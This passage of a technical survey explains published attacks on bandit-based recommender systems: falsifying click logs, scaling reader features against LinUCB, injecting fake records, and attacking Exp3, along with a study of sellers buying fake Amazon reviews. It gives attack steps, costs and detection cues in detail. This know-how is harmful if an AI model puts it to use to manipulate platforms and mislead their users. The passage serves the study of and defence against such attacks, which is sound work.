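To test the attack on real clicks, Ma and colleagues used a log of Yahoo!'s front page covering about three hours on the morning of 1 May 2009, when the same 20 articles were available throughout. Six numbers described each reader. The attacker could alter the first 8,000 visits, and 163,667 other visits were used for testing. They targeted three feature profiles, each of which many people could share, and tried to promote the article that the site ranked lowest for that profile.

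They let the altered rewards take any value from 0 to 1, solved the programme, and then rounded the results, because a click is recorded as either 0 or 1. They tried 10,000 rounding thresholds and kept the one that achieved the goal with the fewest changes. All three attacks succeeded, and all the changes were false clicks on the target article.

| Visits by the targeted profile in the test data | False clicks in the log | Test visits on which the chosen article changed |
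|---|---|---|
| 5,508 | 82 | 53.9% |
| 106 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 1 | 19 | 50.4% |

The 82 records in the largest attack are only 1% of the log, but they increased the number of clicks by about a third. Most visits end without a click, and the effort ratios in the paper imply that the log held only about 250 genuine clicks. If the 20 articles had equal shares of the log, the target's click rate would have risen from about 3% to over 20%. Anyone who compared this with the article's click rate on the previous day would probably notice.

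The attacks also affected many readers the attacker was not targeting, since the site uses the same $\hat\theta_a$ for everyone. The nine false clicks changed the article on about 12,000 test visits to reach 106. Ma and colleagues suggest that a site could use such side effects to detect tampering. In their simulations, however, the median share of affected readers fell from 43.5% to 3.5% as the number of features grew. Sites with detailed reader profiles may therefore be easier to attack without being noticed.

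### Sites that ignore reader features

Liu and Shroff applied the same method to ε-greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling in a setting without reader features. Their attacker also alters a stored batch of rewards before an update and knows which algorithm the site runs. Against ε-greedy, the attacker must make the target article's average reward exceed every other article's by a margin, and against UCB the same condition applies to each article's average plus its bonus. Both optimisation problems always have a solution, because each article's average depends directly on its own stored rewards.

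ε-greedy still explores at random, so after a successful attack the site shows the target on the next visit with probability $1 - \varepsilon(K-1)/K$. Liu and Shroff assume that $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so this probability approaches 1. With 20 articles and the fixed 33% exploration rate in Microsoft's news service, it would be 69%.

Suppose the log contains 900 showings of article A with 90 clicks and 100 showings of article B with 5 clicks, and the attacker wants B's click rate to exceed A's by one percentage point. Adding six false clicks to B would raise its rate to 11%, while suppressing A would require erasing 54 clicks. The quadratic programme would instead spread tiny fractions of a click over all 1,000 records, because it minimises squared changes. Suppressing A usually takes less manipulation when the recommender is running, but in a stored log the number of records is fixed, so promoting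 a rarely shown article takes only small changes.

The disadvantage of promoting B is that the site then collects real clicks on it, which correct the false record. After about 20 more showings, B's average would fall back to A's 10%, so the attack would achieve very little if the site updated after each visit. But a site that retrains once a day keeps showing B until the next update, however many readers arrive.

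### Altering rewards as they arrive

*Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues, 2020) describes how to attack a personalised site while it is running, whereas earlier work altered the stored log. In the first version, the attacker changes the reward after the algorithm has made its choice, as in the attacks on UCB and ε-greedy, but also sees the reader's features.

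Whenever the site shows anything other than a target article, the attacker replaces the reward with random noise that averages zero. On a site that records clicks, the zero-reward attack described earlier would have the same effect. All other articles then appear to have an expected reward of zero for every kind of reader. The attack requires only that the target have a positive expected reward for each reader, and the attacker need not know which algorithm the site uses. The attack cost is $o(T)$ against any learner whose regret grows more slowly than $T$, by the same argument as for learners without features. The paper's summary describes the cost as logarithmic, although its explicit bound for LinUCB grows as $(\log T)^2$.

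A milder version, adapted from Liu and Shroff's online attack, lowers each reward only enough to put the target ahead. Garcelon and colleagues tested both attacks over a million rounds on simulated problems and on rewards derived from the Jester joke ratings and MovieLens film ratings. The table shows the share of rounds in which each algorithm chose the single target arm.

| Algorithm | Jester, no attack | Jester, rewards replaced by noise | MovieLens, no attack | MovieLens, rewards replaced by noise |
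|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | 2.4% | 86.2% | 2.5% | 93.2% |
| Linear Thompson sampling | 2.3% | 78.5% | 3.0% | 84.6% |
| ε-greedy | 2.2% | 99.96% | 0.3% | 99.9% |
| Exp4 | 2.9% | 98.8% | 1.8% | 93.4% |

The milder attack worked better against linear Thompson sampling, which chose the target in 97.7% of rounds on Jester and 99.0% on MovieLens. Exp4, a relative of Exp3, learns which of several advisers to follow. In this experiment it had ten advisers, one of which always recommended the target, so the attacker only had to make that adviser look good.

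Replacing rewards with noise that has a constant average leaves no visible change over time, and Garcelon and colleagues consider this attack hard to detect without earlier knowledge of the articles. Very low click rates are normal in advertising, so they would not necessarily look suspicious. The milder attack changes the apparent rewards over time, so a site with older data could look for it by comparing old and new averages.

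### Altering the reader's features

In another version, the attacker cannot change the rewards but can alter the features before the site sees them. The reader's real interests, and therefore the real clicks, stay the same. The attacker knows LinUCB's current estimates and can work out which article it will choose. If that article is not a target, the attacker multiplies every feature by a large number $c$.

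LinUCB's immediate choice does not change, because every article's prediction and bonus grow by the same factor. But the site then records an ordinary reward for a reader with very large feature values, so the regression estimates a small $\theta_a$ for the chosen article.

The attacker needs to know a lower bound $\nu$ on the target article's expected reward and sets $c = 2/\nu$. Since no expected reward exceeds 1, every non-target article has an estimate of about $\nu/2$ or less after enough altered visits. For example, if the target's click rate is at least 5%, $c$ is 40. An article with a true click rate of 10% then ends up with an estimate of 0.25% for an ordinary reader, and the target overtakes it. Garcelon and colleagues prove that against LinUCB, both the number of times the algorithm chooses a non-target article and the total change to the features grow at most as the cube of $\log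 T$.

Their proof requires every feature vector to be short enough that the enlarged one stays within the site's permitted range. For a target with a 5% click rate, the original vectors can use only a fortieth of that range. In the experiments, the researchers capped the enlarged vectors at the limit, and the attack still worked. With 30% of the arms as targets, LinUCB chose a target in 98.6% of rounds on simulated data, 98.4% on Jester and 99.6% on MovieLens, compared with between 27% and 31% without an attack. The attack had little effect on linear Thompson sampling on the simulated data, where the share rose only from 27.2% to 30.9%, but it worked on the other two datasets. A site could undo this attack by rescaling every feature vector to the same length.

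Because secure connections would usually keep these attackers out, Garcelon and colleagues also examine malware on one reader's computer, which can alter the cookies the site uses to derive that reader's features. The attacker looks for the smallest change in features that makes the site show this reader a target article. The attacker again needs to know the site's internal estimates, and has to alter the features at every visit by that reader, so the total change grows in proportion to the number of visits.

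No such change exists for some articles. Suppose the site's estimates have no remaining uncertainty, with $\theta = (0.4, 0)$ for article A, $(0, 0.4)$ for article C and $(0.2, 0.2)$ for the target B. Whatever features the attacker sends, B's prediction is the average of the other two, so it can never exceed both. In general, LinUCB keeps a region of plausible values for each $\theta_a$. The attack is possible only if some plausible value for the target lies outside the convex hull of the other articles' regions, meaning that no weighted average of their plausible values equals it.

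When the researchers solved the attacker's problem in full, LinUCB showed the infected reader the target on 88.3% of that reader's visits in the simulated data and on over 99.9% in Jester and MovieLens. With a faster approximation, the figures were 13.8% in the simulated data, 97.8% in Jester and 4.1% in MovieLens. The Jester result is consistent with the geometry, since only 5% of its jokes had vectors inside the convex hull of the others, compared with 20% of the simulated arms.

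### Why shared parameters can protect the learner

In all the models so far, each article has its own $\theta_a$, so false rewards for A affect only the estimate for A. Many sites instead describe articles by features and learn a single set of weights for all of them. Wang, Xu and Wang (2021) study this case in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*. Article $a$ has known features $x_a$ and an expected reward of $x_a^\top \theta^*$, with the same unknown $\theta^*$ for every article. A false reward for A now shifts the predictions for other articles too, which may hinder the attacker.

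To succeed at a cost of $o(T)$, the attacker has to leave almost all of the target's rewards unaltered, because the site will be showing the target nearly all the time. The false weights must therefore agree with the truth about the target while ranking every other article below it. Let $\tilde x$ be the target's features and $\theta_\parallel^*$ the part of $\theta^*$ that points in the same direction as $\tilde x$. The attacker can choose only the part $\tilde\theta_\perp$ at right angles to it. Wang and colleagues solve

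$$\max_{\epsilon,\,\tilde\theta_\perp} \epsilon \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tilde x^\top \theta_\parallel^* \ge \epsilon + x_a^\top(\theta_\parallel^* + \tilde\theta_\perp) \ \text{ for every } x_a \ne \tilde x,$$

$$\tilde x^\top \tilde\theta_\perp = 0, \qquad \lVert \theta_\parallel^* + \tilde\theta_\perp \rVert_2 \le 1.$$

The problem is attackable exactly when the largest possible $\epsilon$ is positive. Limiting the length of the weights keeps the false rewards on the same scale as the real ones.

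The paper illustrates the condition with a two-dimensional example, which also works with smaller numbers that respect this limit. The first feature is an article's political slant, negative for left and positive for right, and the second is its news value. Readers' true weights are $\theta^* = (0.5, 0.5)$, and the reward is reading time in minutes. The target B has features $(0, 0.4)$, and readers spend 0.2 minutes on it. Article A has features $(0.4, 0.8)$, and readers spend 0.6 minutes on it.

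The attacker succeeds if the site has only these two articles. B's unaltered reading times fix the weight on news value at 0.5, but B has no slant, so the recommender can't learn the weight on slant from them. The attacker pretends that this weight is −0.8, as if readers disliked right-leaning articles, and reports reading times for A that average $0.4 \times (-0.8) + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.08$ minutes. B's average of 0.2 minutes is now the highest on the site. The attacker has to lower the reading time by about 0.52 minutes each time A is shown, but the recommender soon shows A only rarely.

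Suppose the site also has a left-leaning article C with features $(-0.4, 0.8)$ and a true reading time of 0.2 minutes. The same false weights predict 0.72 minutes for C, so the site would switch to C. Choosing other false weights doesn't help, because the average of A's and C's features is $(0, 0.8)$, twice B's. Any weights that correctly predict B's 0.2 minutes must therefore predict an average of 0.4 minutes for A and C. At least one of them beats B by 0.2 minutes or more, so the largest $\epsilon$ is −0.2.

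Wang and colleagues prove that LinUCB resists every attack of cost $o(T)$ in such a case. If the attacker did get B shown almost every time, the true rewards from B would outweigh the false ones and make LinUCB's prediction for B accurate. LinUCB would then rank A or C higher and stop showing B.

This protection depends on the target. In the same three-article example, an attacker who prefers C can use the false weights $(-0.1, 0.2)$, which predict 0.2 minutes for C, 0.12 for A and 0.08 for B. The protection also depends on the site using the shared weights. Ordinary UCB treats the articles as unrelated, so an attacker who prefers B can lower the estimates for A and C separately.

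Because the attacker may not know $\theta^*$ at first, Wang and colleagues propose an attack that begins by falsifying all rewards for about $\sqrt{T}$ rounds so that the site shows the target often. The attacker then uses the target's true rewards to estimate whether the problem is attackable and, if so, which false weights to use. The total change to the rewards is of order $T^{3/4}$, up to logarithmic factors, against LinUCB, and of order $T^{4/5}$ against a version designed to tolerate corrupted rewards. For a million rounds these are roughly 32,000 and 63,000 before constants, far more than the attacks on ordinary UCB require.

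When the attack on LinUCB enters its second stage, the attacker corrects all the earlier false rewards for the target with one enormous reward, which a site that checks the range of its data would reject. The simulations used 30 arms with ten features each, and the researchers redrew the problem until it was attackable, so the results show that the attack can work but not how often real sites would be vulnerable.

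*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extends the test to problems where each choice affects the next situation. When there is only one step, its condition is the same as that of Wang and colleagues.

### Neural networks and reward models

Attackers can calculate the effect of changing features more easily for linear models than for neural contextual bandits, which predict rewards with a neural network that is harder to analyse from outside. *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits* (Telikani and Gandomi, 2026) presents AdvBandit, an attack on these neural bandits. The attacker sees the true features and the learner's choices, but not the rewards or the network. The attacker can shift each feature by a limited amount before the learner chooses.

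AdvBandit first observes the learner's choices and trains a substitute network to imitate them. It then uses the substitute to calculate small changes in the features that should make the learner choose the arm with the lowest estimated reward. Three weights determine how much the calculation favours success, features that look statistically normal, and smooth changes from one attack to the next. The attacker runs a second bandit algorithm to learn which weights work best. Because the learner keeps updating, the attacker retrains the substitute at regular intervals and saves its limited number of attacks for when they look promising.

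The experiments covered five neural bandits on Yelp, MovieLens and Disin, a dataset from research on fake news. In the standard setting, the attacker could intervene in 200 of 5,000 rounds. On Yelp, AdvBandit succeeded 78.8% of the time against NeuralUCB and 76.6% against Neural-LinUCB, both of which choose by upper confidence bounds. It succeeded 66.0% of the time against NeuralTS, which uses Thompson sampling. Against the two algorithms designed to resist corruption, the success rate was 58.2% for RobustBandit and 53.4% for R-NeuralUCB. Averaged over the three datasets, AdvBandit got R-NeuralUCB to choose its target 47% to 55% of the time, depending on the budget, compared with 21% to 33% for the best earlier attack.

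The paper's theoretical guarantee is less convincing than these results. It depends on a margin calculated by subtracting $2L\epsilon$ from the true gap between the best arm and the target. Here $\epsilon$ is the largest permitted change in a feature, and $L$ limits how fast rewards can vary with the features. Telikani and Gandomi interpret a positive margin to mean that the attacker can close the gap. But by their definition, it seems to mean that the gap would be too large for the permitted changes to close if the learner's predictions were accurate.

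An attacker might also tamper with the source of the rewards instead of the individual records. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026), which is about false records added to a learner's starting log, cites work by Hosseini and co-authors (2026) on a bandit trained offline with a reward model. In that work, the attacker perturbs the reward model before training begins, which requires access to the model but not to the readers or their clicks. The learner has no live interaction afterwards, so no honest clicks can correct what it has learned.

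## Fake accounts and fake reviews

To inject fake data, an attacker needs only accounts that can submit clicks, ratings or reviews. If the site accepts only valid values, such as one to five stars, the attacker has to rely on the number of false records rather than on extreme values.

### What sellers pay for a five-star review

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) examines how Amazon sellers obtain fake reviews. *Essays on Platform Policies, Ratings and Innovation* (He, 2023) gives a full account of the study. Sellers recruit reviewers in private Facebook groups. Between March and October 2020, the researchers found about 23 such groups on an average day. Each had about 16,000 members, many of whom probably belonged to several groups, and about 568 requests for reviews a day. A recruit orders the product, posts a five-star review and gets the price back through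 PayPal. For about 15% of products, sellers offered an extra payment, which averaged $6.24. Because the recruit has bought the product, Amazon labels the review a verified purchase.

From October 2019 to June 2020, research assistants picked about 1,500 products from these posts, and the team tracked their reviews, prices and sales on Amazon. After recruiting began, the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled, and their average rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars. Estimated sales rose from about 16 to 20 units a week, and the products moved up in Amazon's search results. When recruiting stopped, sales and ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%, but the products largely kept their search positions for at least two months.

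Many sellers cut prices and bought advertising at the same time, so fake reviews may not explain all of the extra sales. To isolate the reviews' effect, the researchers used Amazon's mass deletion of reviews in mid-March 2020. Sellers of 78 products had started recruiting reviewers around that date but gained almost no reviews. After matching products by age, rating and number of reviews, the researchers compared 48 of these products with 987 others. The sales rank of the others fell by 31% relative to the 48, and a lower rank means higher sales.

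Amazon deleted about 43% of the reviews on products whose sellers recruited reviewers, but the median deletion came 53 days after posting, after most campaigns had ended. Buyers of fake reviews draw on a fairly small pool of reviewers, which makes these buyers easier to detect, according to Nautilus' *How Can We Spot Fake Product Reviews*.

He also calculates the cost of a review. Suppose a product sells for $25 and costs $15 to make. The seller refunds the $25 but receives most of it back from Amazon as the proceeds of a sale. The seller's net cost is the production cost, sales tax, the PayPal fee and Amazon's 8% commission, about $19 in all. Each genuine sale earns $8, so the seller recovers the cost after 2.4 extra sales. A one-star review of a rival's $25 product would cost about $27, because the seller would get none of the money back. Many other sellers would also share the benefit.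 He therefore expects sellers to promote their own products rather than buy negative reviews of their rivals' products.

The study documents fake reviews, not an attack on a known bandit algorithm. The researchers observed the products' search positions but not how Amazon sets them, and higher sales alone might have moved the products up. The study is relevant to bandits because it found that outsiders can buy large numbers of records that pass for genuine.

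### Suppressing an article with false records

In *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, Qirun Zeng and co-authors considered an attacker who can add a false record for any article at any time, even one the site has not just shown. The site treats each false record as a real visit, so it updates the article's average, adds one to its number of showings and moves on to the next round.

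The attacker again wants the site to show B instead of the better article A, and uses the same ceiling for A's average as Jun and colleagues, $\hat\mu(B) - 2\beta(n_B) - m$. An attacker who cannot adjust A's reward at each showing needs to know how long A will stay away after a single intervention. The paper's suppression lemma answers this for UCB with the bonus $3\sigma\sqrt{\log t/n_A}$. If A's average is at or below the ceiling and A has $n_A$ records, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the site does not show A again before round

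$$\exp\!\left(\frac{m^2}{9\sigma^2}\, n_A\right).$$

This is the earlier limit on how often the site shows A under attack, solved for $t$ instead of $n_A$. While the site is not showing A, A's bonus grows only through $\log t$, so the time it takes for the bonus to exceed the margin $m$ grows exponentially with $n_A$.

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $m = 0.3$, the exponent is $0.04\,n_A$. If A has 100 records, the lemma guarantees its absence only until round 55. With 200 records, the guarantee lasts until about round 3,000, and with 346, until just over round one million. False records therefore help the attacker by lowering A's average and, because the site counts them as showings, by shrinking its bonus too.

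### One batch or many small ones

The simplest attack in the paper, simultaneous injection, waits until A has had $9\sigma^2 \log T/m^2$ showings, which is 346 for a million rounds and the values above. The attacker then adds

$$n_A \cdot \frac{\hat\mu(A) - \ell}{\ell - r_{\min}}$$

false records with the lowest valid reward $r_{\min}$, where $\ell$ is the ceiling. Suppose 80% of A's 346 readers liked it and the ceiling is 0.2. The attacker needs 1,038 false dislikes. If the ceiling is 0.05, the number rises to 5,190, because each dislike is now barely below the average the attacker is trying to reach. The attacker can mix in some better ratings to make the batch look natural, but that takes more records.

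A thousand dislikes arriving at once might attract attention, so in the second attack, periodic bounded injection, the attacker adds at most $f$ records per article at a time and then waits. The suppression lemma gives the longest the attacker can wait and still add the next batch before A can return. The paper proves the same limits on the number of false records and on showings of other articles as for the single batch.

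That proof assumes the first small batch is enough to put A behind B, which may be impossible on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, if 80% of 346 readers liked A, ten false dislikes lower its average only to 78%.

The single batch also needs room at the bottom of the scale, since no number of valid records can push an average below $r_{\min}$. The theorems assume

$$r_{\min} \le \mu(B) - 3\beta(1) - m,$$

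where $\beta(1)$ is the uncertainty after a single showing. With ten articles and the settings of the paper's main experiment, the lowest reward would have to be 5.7 below B's mean, which is impossible when rewards run from 0 to 1. The authors point out that a weaker condition is enough in practice: the ceiling must be above $r_{\min}$ when the attacker adds the records. Even that takes patience. If half of B's readers like it, the ceiling rises above zero only after about 1,000 showings of B.

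### Results against UCB and Thompson sampling

In the main experiment, the arms were ten films from the MovieLens ratings, and the target was the least popular one. Under both attacks, UCB chose the target in 99.68% of a million rounds. Nearly all the exceptions came from the initial wait, when each of the nine other films was shown 346 times, which adds up to 0.31% of the rounds. When the researchers added the same number of false records at random times, UCB chose the target in only 0.02% of rounds.

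A second experiment used Thompson sampling and simulated rewards. The target's mean was 0.45, and its nine rivals' means ranged from 0.5 to 0.9. Both attacks reached 99.99% with an average of fewer than 18 false records. However, each rival had about 14 genuine rewards before its first false one, so it would take about 70 false zeros just to lower the nine averages to the target's. The false rewards must therefore have been negative, far below any genuine reward in the simulation. The paper gives an upper limit of 1 for the rewards in its experiments but no lower limit. These results do not show how many records an attacker would need on a site that accepts only 0 and 1.

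The paper extends the method to any algorithm, including ε-greedy, that rarely tries an arm whose average reward stays below another arm's. Because ε-greedy still shows A at random, the attacker has to add enough records in advance to outweigh the genuine rewards A earns from being shown.

The analysis also assumes that the site receives genuine feedback only on what it has just shown. On a review site, customers may find A through a search engine or a friend and rate it anyway. If such ratings arrive steadily, the attacker may have to keep adding false ones at a steady rate, in which case the attack no longer counts as successful. The analysis also leaves out filtering and user identities, which a real platform would probably use first.

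### False records in the starting log

Many sites give a new bandit algorithm their historical data so that it doesn't start from nothing. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng et al., October 2026) studies an attacker who can add valid records to this data but has no access after the launch, when all the feedback is genuine. The attacker tries to add as few false records as possible while making UCB choose the target in every round.

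The attacks described so far mostly work by making the alternatives look bad. This takes a very large number of false records when the target's own average is near zero. Suppose almost nobody clicks on B. However many false zeros A receives, its average can't fall below zero, so B's average can never be far above A's. A's bonus then has to shrink almost to the size of B's, which requires almost as many records for A as for B. With several rivals, the false records would outnumber the genuine ones. The attacker therefore has to raise B's average as well.

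Suppose the attacker wants to keep B's average reward $\rho$ above the bottom of a scale of width $R$. Over $T$ rounds, genuine rewards near the bottom will dilute any false records the attacker adds at the start. To keep the average at that height until the end, the attacker needs about $T\rho/R$ false records with the highest reward.

Each of the $K-1$ rivals gets false records with the lowest reward. Its average is then near the bottom, and the site will not show it as long as its bonus is below $\rho$:

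$$3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{n}} \le \rho, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge \frac{9\sigma^2\log T}{\rho^2}.$$

The total number of false records is approximately

$$\frac{T\rho}{R} + \frac{9\sigma^2 (K-1)\log T}{\rho^2}.$$

A higher $\rho$ means more praise for B but fewer attacks on its rivals. Setting the derivative with respect to $\rho$ to zero gives

$$\frac{T}{R} = \frac{18\sigma^2(K-1)\log T}{\rho^3}, \qquad \rho = \left(\frac{18R\sigma^2(K-1)\log T}{T}\right)^{1/3}.$$

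Multiplying the first equation by $\rho/2$ shows that the rivals' combined share of the total is half of B's. Two thirds of the false records therefore promote B, however many rivals there are.

For a million rounds, ten articles, $R = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the best $\rho$ is 0.0824. The attacker adds about 82,400 false clicks for B and 41,200 records without a click for the other nine articles (about 4,600 each), roughly 124,000 records in total, or 12% of all rounds. At the $19 per review in the Amazon example, the false clicks for B alone would cost about $1.6 million, although clicks from free accounts would presumably be much cheaper.

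By the usual definition, this attack is successful. Its cost grows as $T^{2/3}(K\log T)^{1/3}$, which is a vanishing share of $T$. But the share vanishes very slowly, as the same formula shows for other values of $T$:

| Rounds | False records | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 25,000 | 25% |
| 1 million | 124,000 | 12% |
| 10 million | 604,000 | 6% |
| 1 billion | 14 million | 1.4% |

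Zeng and colleagues prove that no attacker can do noticeably better when the target is this close to the bottom. Let $n_B$ now stand for the false records for B, $M$ for those on all its rivals together, and $\Lambda$ for the minimum total calculated above. B must still win in the last round, which requires, up to small terms,

$$n_B^2\, M \ge \tfrac{4}{27}\Lambda^3.$$

For a fixed total, the left side is largest when $n_B$ is two thirds of that total. With a total of $\Lambda$, this maximum just reaches the required value, so any other split would need more than $\Lambda$ records.

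### When promotion isn't needed

A more popular target requires far fewer false records. If the attacker can be confident that half of B's readers will click, B's genuine average is well above 0.0824, and the attacker only needs to suppress the rivals. This takes about 1,100 false records for the same ten articles and million rounds. If B's click rate is 5%, promoting B still helps, but only has to raise its average from 0.05 to 0.0824. The attack then takes about 74,000 false records in total, compared with 112,000 if the attacker only suppresses the rivals.

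Zeng and colleagues liken their result to Amazon sellers buying praise for their own products, but the sellers' reason is probably different. The products studied by He and colleagues had an average rating of 4.4 stars when recruiting began, far from the bottom of the scale. The explanation from He and colleagues, that a bad review of a rival costs more and benefits the seller less than a good review of the seller's own product, fits better.

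The division also depends on the algorithm. Thompson sampling gives the same two thirds, because the spread of its random draws shrinks with the number of records just as UCB's bonus does. For ε-greedy, the attack divides the false records equally between the target and its rivals. They only have to outweigh the genuine rewards from random exploration, which more records don't reduce, and the number needed falls as $1/\rho$ instead of $1/\rho^2$. With $\varepsilon_t = K/t$ after the first ten rounds and otherwise the same figures, the paper's formula gives about 31,000 false records, a quarter of the number for UCB. UCB is easier to manipulate than ε-greedy when attackers can make unbounded changes to rewards, but it is harder here because every rival needs thousands of records before its bonus is small enough.

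### Promoting *Glitter*

Zeng and colleagues tested the attack on ratings from MovieLens-25M, counting four stars or more as 1 and anything lower as 0. The target was *Glitter*, a film that only 11 of 669 raters gave at least four stars. The other films were those with the most ratings. The main test used ten films, a million rounds and the same $\sigma$ as the example above.

In every run, UCB chose *Glitter* in every round after the launch. As the researchers increased the number of rounds, the total number of false records approached the theoretical minimum, and the share of those records promoting *Glitter* approached two thirds.

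They compared this with the zero-reward attack described earlier, which requires access throughout. Under that attack, UCB still chose other films in nearly half of the million rounds. *Glitter*'s average is only 0.016, so rivals that receive zeros fall just slightly behind it. UCB's formula implies that each rival needs about 53,000 zeros before its bonus is too small to make up the difference, or about 480,000 rounds for all nine. The attack by Xu and colleagues has a similar problem, because the manipulation it requires grows without limit as the target's mean approaches zero.

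In the tests, the site had only five genuine ratings per film, 50 in all. At a million rounds, the attacker adds more than 2,000 false records to the site's historical data for every genuine one. Anyone who compared the log with the site's past traffic would notice. The theory also assumes a small genuine log. A larger one would make the films' averages harder to shift but would reduce the bonuses that the attacker has to overcome, and Zeng and colleagues leave open how this would change the attack cost.

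## Exp3: an algorithm built for hostile rewards

The guarantees for UCB, ε-greedy and Thompson sampling assume that each article has a fixed average reward. A natural response to the attacks described so far is to use an algorithm that doesn't need this assumption. The best known is Exp3, short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation". Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues designed it for rewards that an adversary controls completely in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (2002). Their motivating example was choosing routes through a communication network, where delays may not follow any stable distribution.

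### How Exp3 chooses

The site gives each of its $K$ articles a weight $w(a)$, which starts at 1. In every round it does the following:

1. It turns the weights into probabilities, $p(a) = (1-\gamma)\,\dfrac{w(a)}{\sum_b w(b)} + \dfrac{\gamma}{K}$, where $\gamma$ is a small share of purely random exploration.
2. It draws an article from these probabilities and records a reward $r$ between 0 and 1.
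3. It divides the reward by the probability of the choice. The estimate is $\hat r(a) = r/p(a)$ for the article it showed and 0 for all the others.
4. It multiplies each weight by $\exp(\gamma \hat r(a)/K)$.

The division in the third step is called *importance weighting*. On average the estimate is $p(a) \cdot r/p(a) = r$, so the site has an unbiased estimate of every article's reward in every round, even though it observes only one reward. Microsoft's news service also used importance weighting to evaluate ways of choosing articles.

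The random draw is essential because an adversary who has to set the rewards before it can't know which article the site will show. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, describe what happens when an adversary knows the site's rule and can predict its choices. With two articles, the adversary sets the rewards so that every reader would ignore the article the site is about to show but would click on the other. The site never gets a click, while one of the two articles, if shown every time, would have earned a click on at least half of the visits.

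### What the guarantee covers

Auer and colleagues prove that Exp3's expected regret is at most $2.63\sqrt{TK\log K}$ for any sequence of rewards between 0 and 1. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi analyse a version that uses losses (one minus the reward) and has no separate exploration share. It multiplies the weight of the article it showed by $\exp(-\eta \cdot \text{loss}/p)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With the right $\eta$, its regret bound is $\sqrt{2TK\log K}$, or about 1,670 clicks for two articles and a million visits. No algorithm can guarantee regret of a lower order than $\sqrt{TK}$ on every sequence.

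Exp3's guarantee compares the learner with the best single article, using the rewards that reach the learner. If someone alters the rewards before they arrive, the guarantee applies to the altered rewards. Unlike policy regret, it also does not account for how readers react to earlier choices.

This is enough to withstand a small amount of pre-choice corruption. Changing the rewards by a total of $C$ can lower the best article's total reward by at most $C$ and raise the learner's by at most $C$, so the regret on the true rewards is at most $2C$ higher. In the example by Xu and colleagues, corrupting 100 of 50,000 rounds kept UCB on an arm with a mean reward of 0.8 when another arm had a mean of 0.9. Exp3's expected regret there would be at most $372 + 200 = 572$. Each choice of the worse arm adds 0.1 to the expected regret, so Exp3 would choose that arm in at most about 5,700 rounds on average.

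### Turning the guarantee against the learner

A post-choice attacker can keep altering rewards throughout the attack. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) shows that Exp3's regret guarantee then helps the attacker. If the target is the best arm in the altered data, the learner has to choose it to keep regret low. Jun and colleagues used the same argument for algorithms with logarithmic regret.

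In their easy scenario, the target's reward is at least $\rho$ in every round. The attacker leaves the target alone and reports 0 for every other arm, as in the zero-reward attack on UCB. Each choice of another arm now costs the learner at least $\rho$ in recorded reward. If the learner's regret is at most $M T^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between ½ and 1, then

$$\rho \cdot (\text{choices of other arms}) \le M T^{\alpha}.$$

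The learner therefore chooses other arms at most $MT^{\alpha}/\rho$ times. The attacker changes the reward by at most 1 each time, so the attack cost has the same upper bound. The attacker doesn't need to know which algorithm the learner uses.

Clicks do not meet the condition, because even a popular article gets no click on most visits. But if the clicks are random, the same argument works with the target's click rate in place of $\rho$. Suppose again that article A has a click rate of 10% and the target, B, has a click rate of 5%. Over a million visits, Exp3 shows A at most about $1{,}670/0.05 \approx 33{,}000$ times on average, and the attacker erases about 3,300 clicks, compared with about 900 in the same attack on UCB1. Exp3 may therefore be harder to manipulate, but the site still loses about 48,000 clicks.

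In the general scenario, the target arm may earn nothing. Reporting 0 for the other arms would then only tie them with the target, so the attacker also raises the target's reward to at least $t^{\alpha+\epsilon-1}$ in round $t$. For Exp3, $\alpha$ is ½ and the best choice of $\epsilon$ is ¼, which makes the minimum $t^{-1/4}$. It falls to 0.1 by round 10,000 and to 0.03 by round one million. A site that records clicks would reject a fraction of a click, but the attacker could instead add a whole false click with probability equal to that fraction.

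A larger $\epsilon$ makes the learner choose other arms less often, at most on the order of $T^{1-\epsilon}$ times, but the total added to the target's rewards can reach the order of $T^{\alpha+\epsilon}$. These two orders are equal at $\epsilon = (1-\alpha)/2$, which gives an attack cost of order $T^{(1+\alpha)/2}$. For Exp3 this is $T^{3/4}$, compared with $T^{1/2}$ in the easy scenario. In both scenarios, the upper bound on the attack cost is lower when the learner has a better regret rate. A learner with $\alpha = \tfrac{2}{3}$, for example, would raise the order to $T^{2/3}$ in the easy scenario and $T^{5/6}$ in the other.

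Ma and Zhou tested the attacks on two problems, each with two arms. The better arm's reward was always 1, and the target's was always 0.5 in the first problem and 0 in the second. They attacked Exp3 and ExpRb, an algorithm by Yang and co-authors (2020) that tolerates post-choice attacks up to a budget it must be given in advance. The table shows how often each learner chose the target in a million rounds, and the attack cost.

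| Learner | Target's reward 0.5: chosen | Attack cost | Target's reward 0: chosen | Attack cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exp3 | 98.5% | 14,500 | 92.4% | 114,000 |
| ExpRb, budget 1,000 | 98.3% | 17,300 | 89.7% | 140,000 |
| ExpRb, budget 15,800 | 89.7% | 103,000 | 66.5% | 362,000 |
| ExpRb, budget 251,000 | 63.2% | 368,000 | 50.7% | 515,000 |

Without an attack, Exp3 chose the target in 1.5% of rounds in the first problem and 0.8% in the second. Under attack in the first problem, it chose the other arm about 15,000 times. With the standard learning rate, it would have done so at most about 3,300 times, so the tests probably used a different rate.

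The results for ExpRb do not contradict its guarantee, because the attacker exceeded the assumed budget in every test. With the largest budget, the attacker had to make substantial changes to the rewards, averaging 0.37 per round in the first problem and 0.52 in the second. In the second problem, the attacker did only as well as random choice between the two arms would have.

### How importance weighting amplifies tampering

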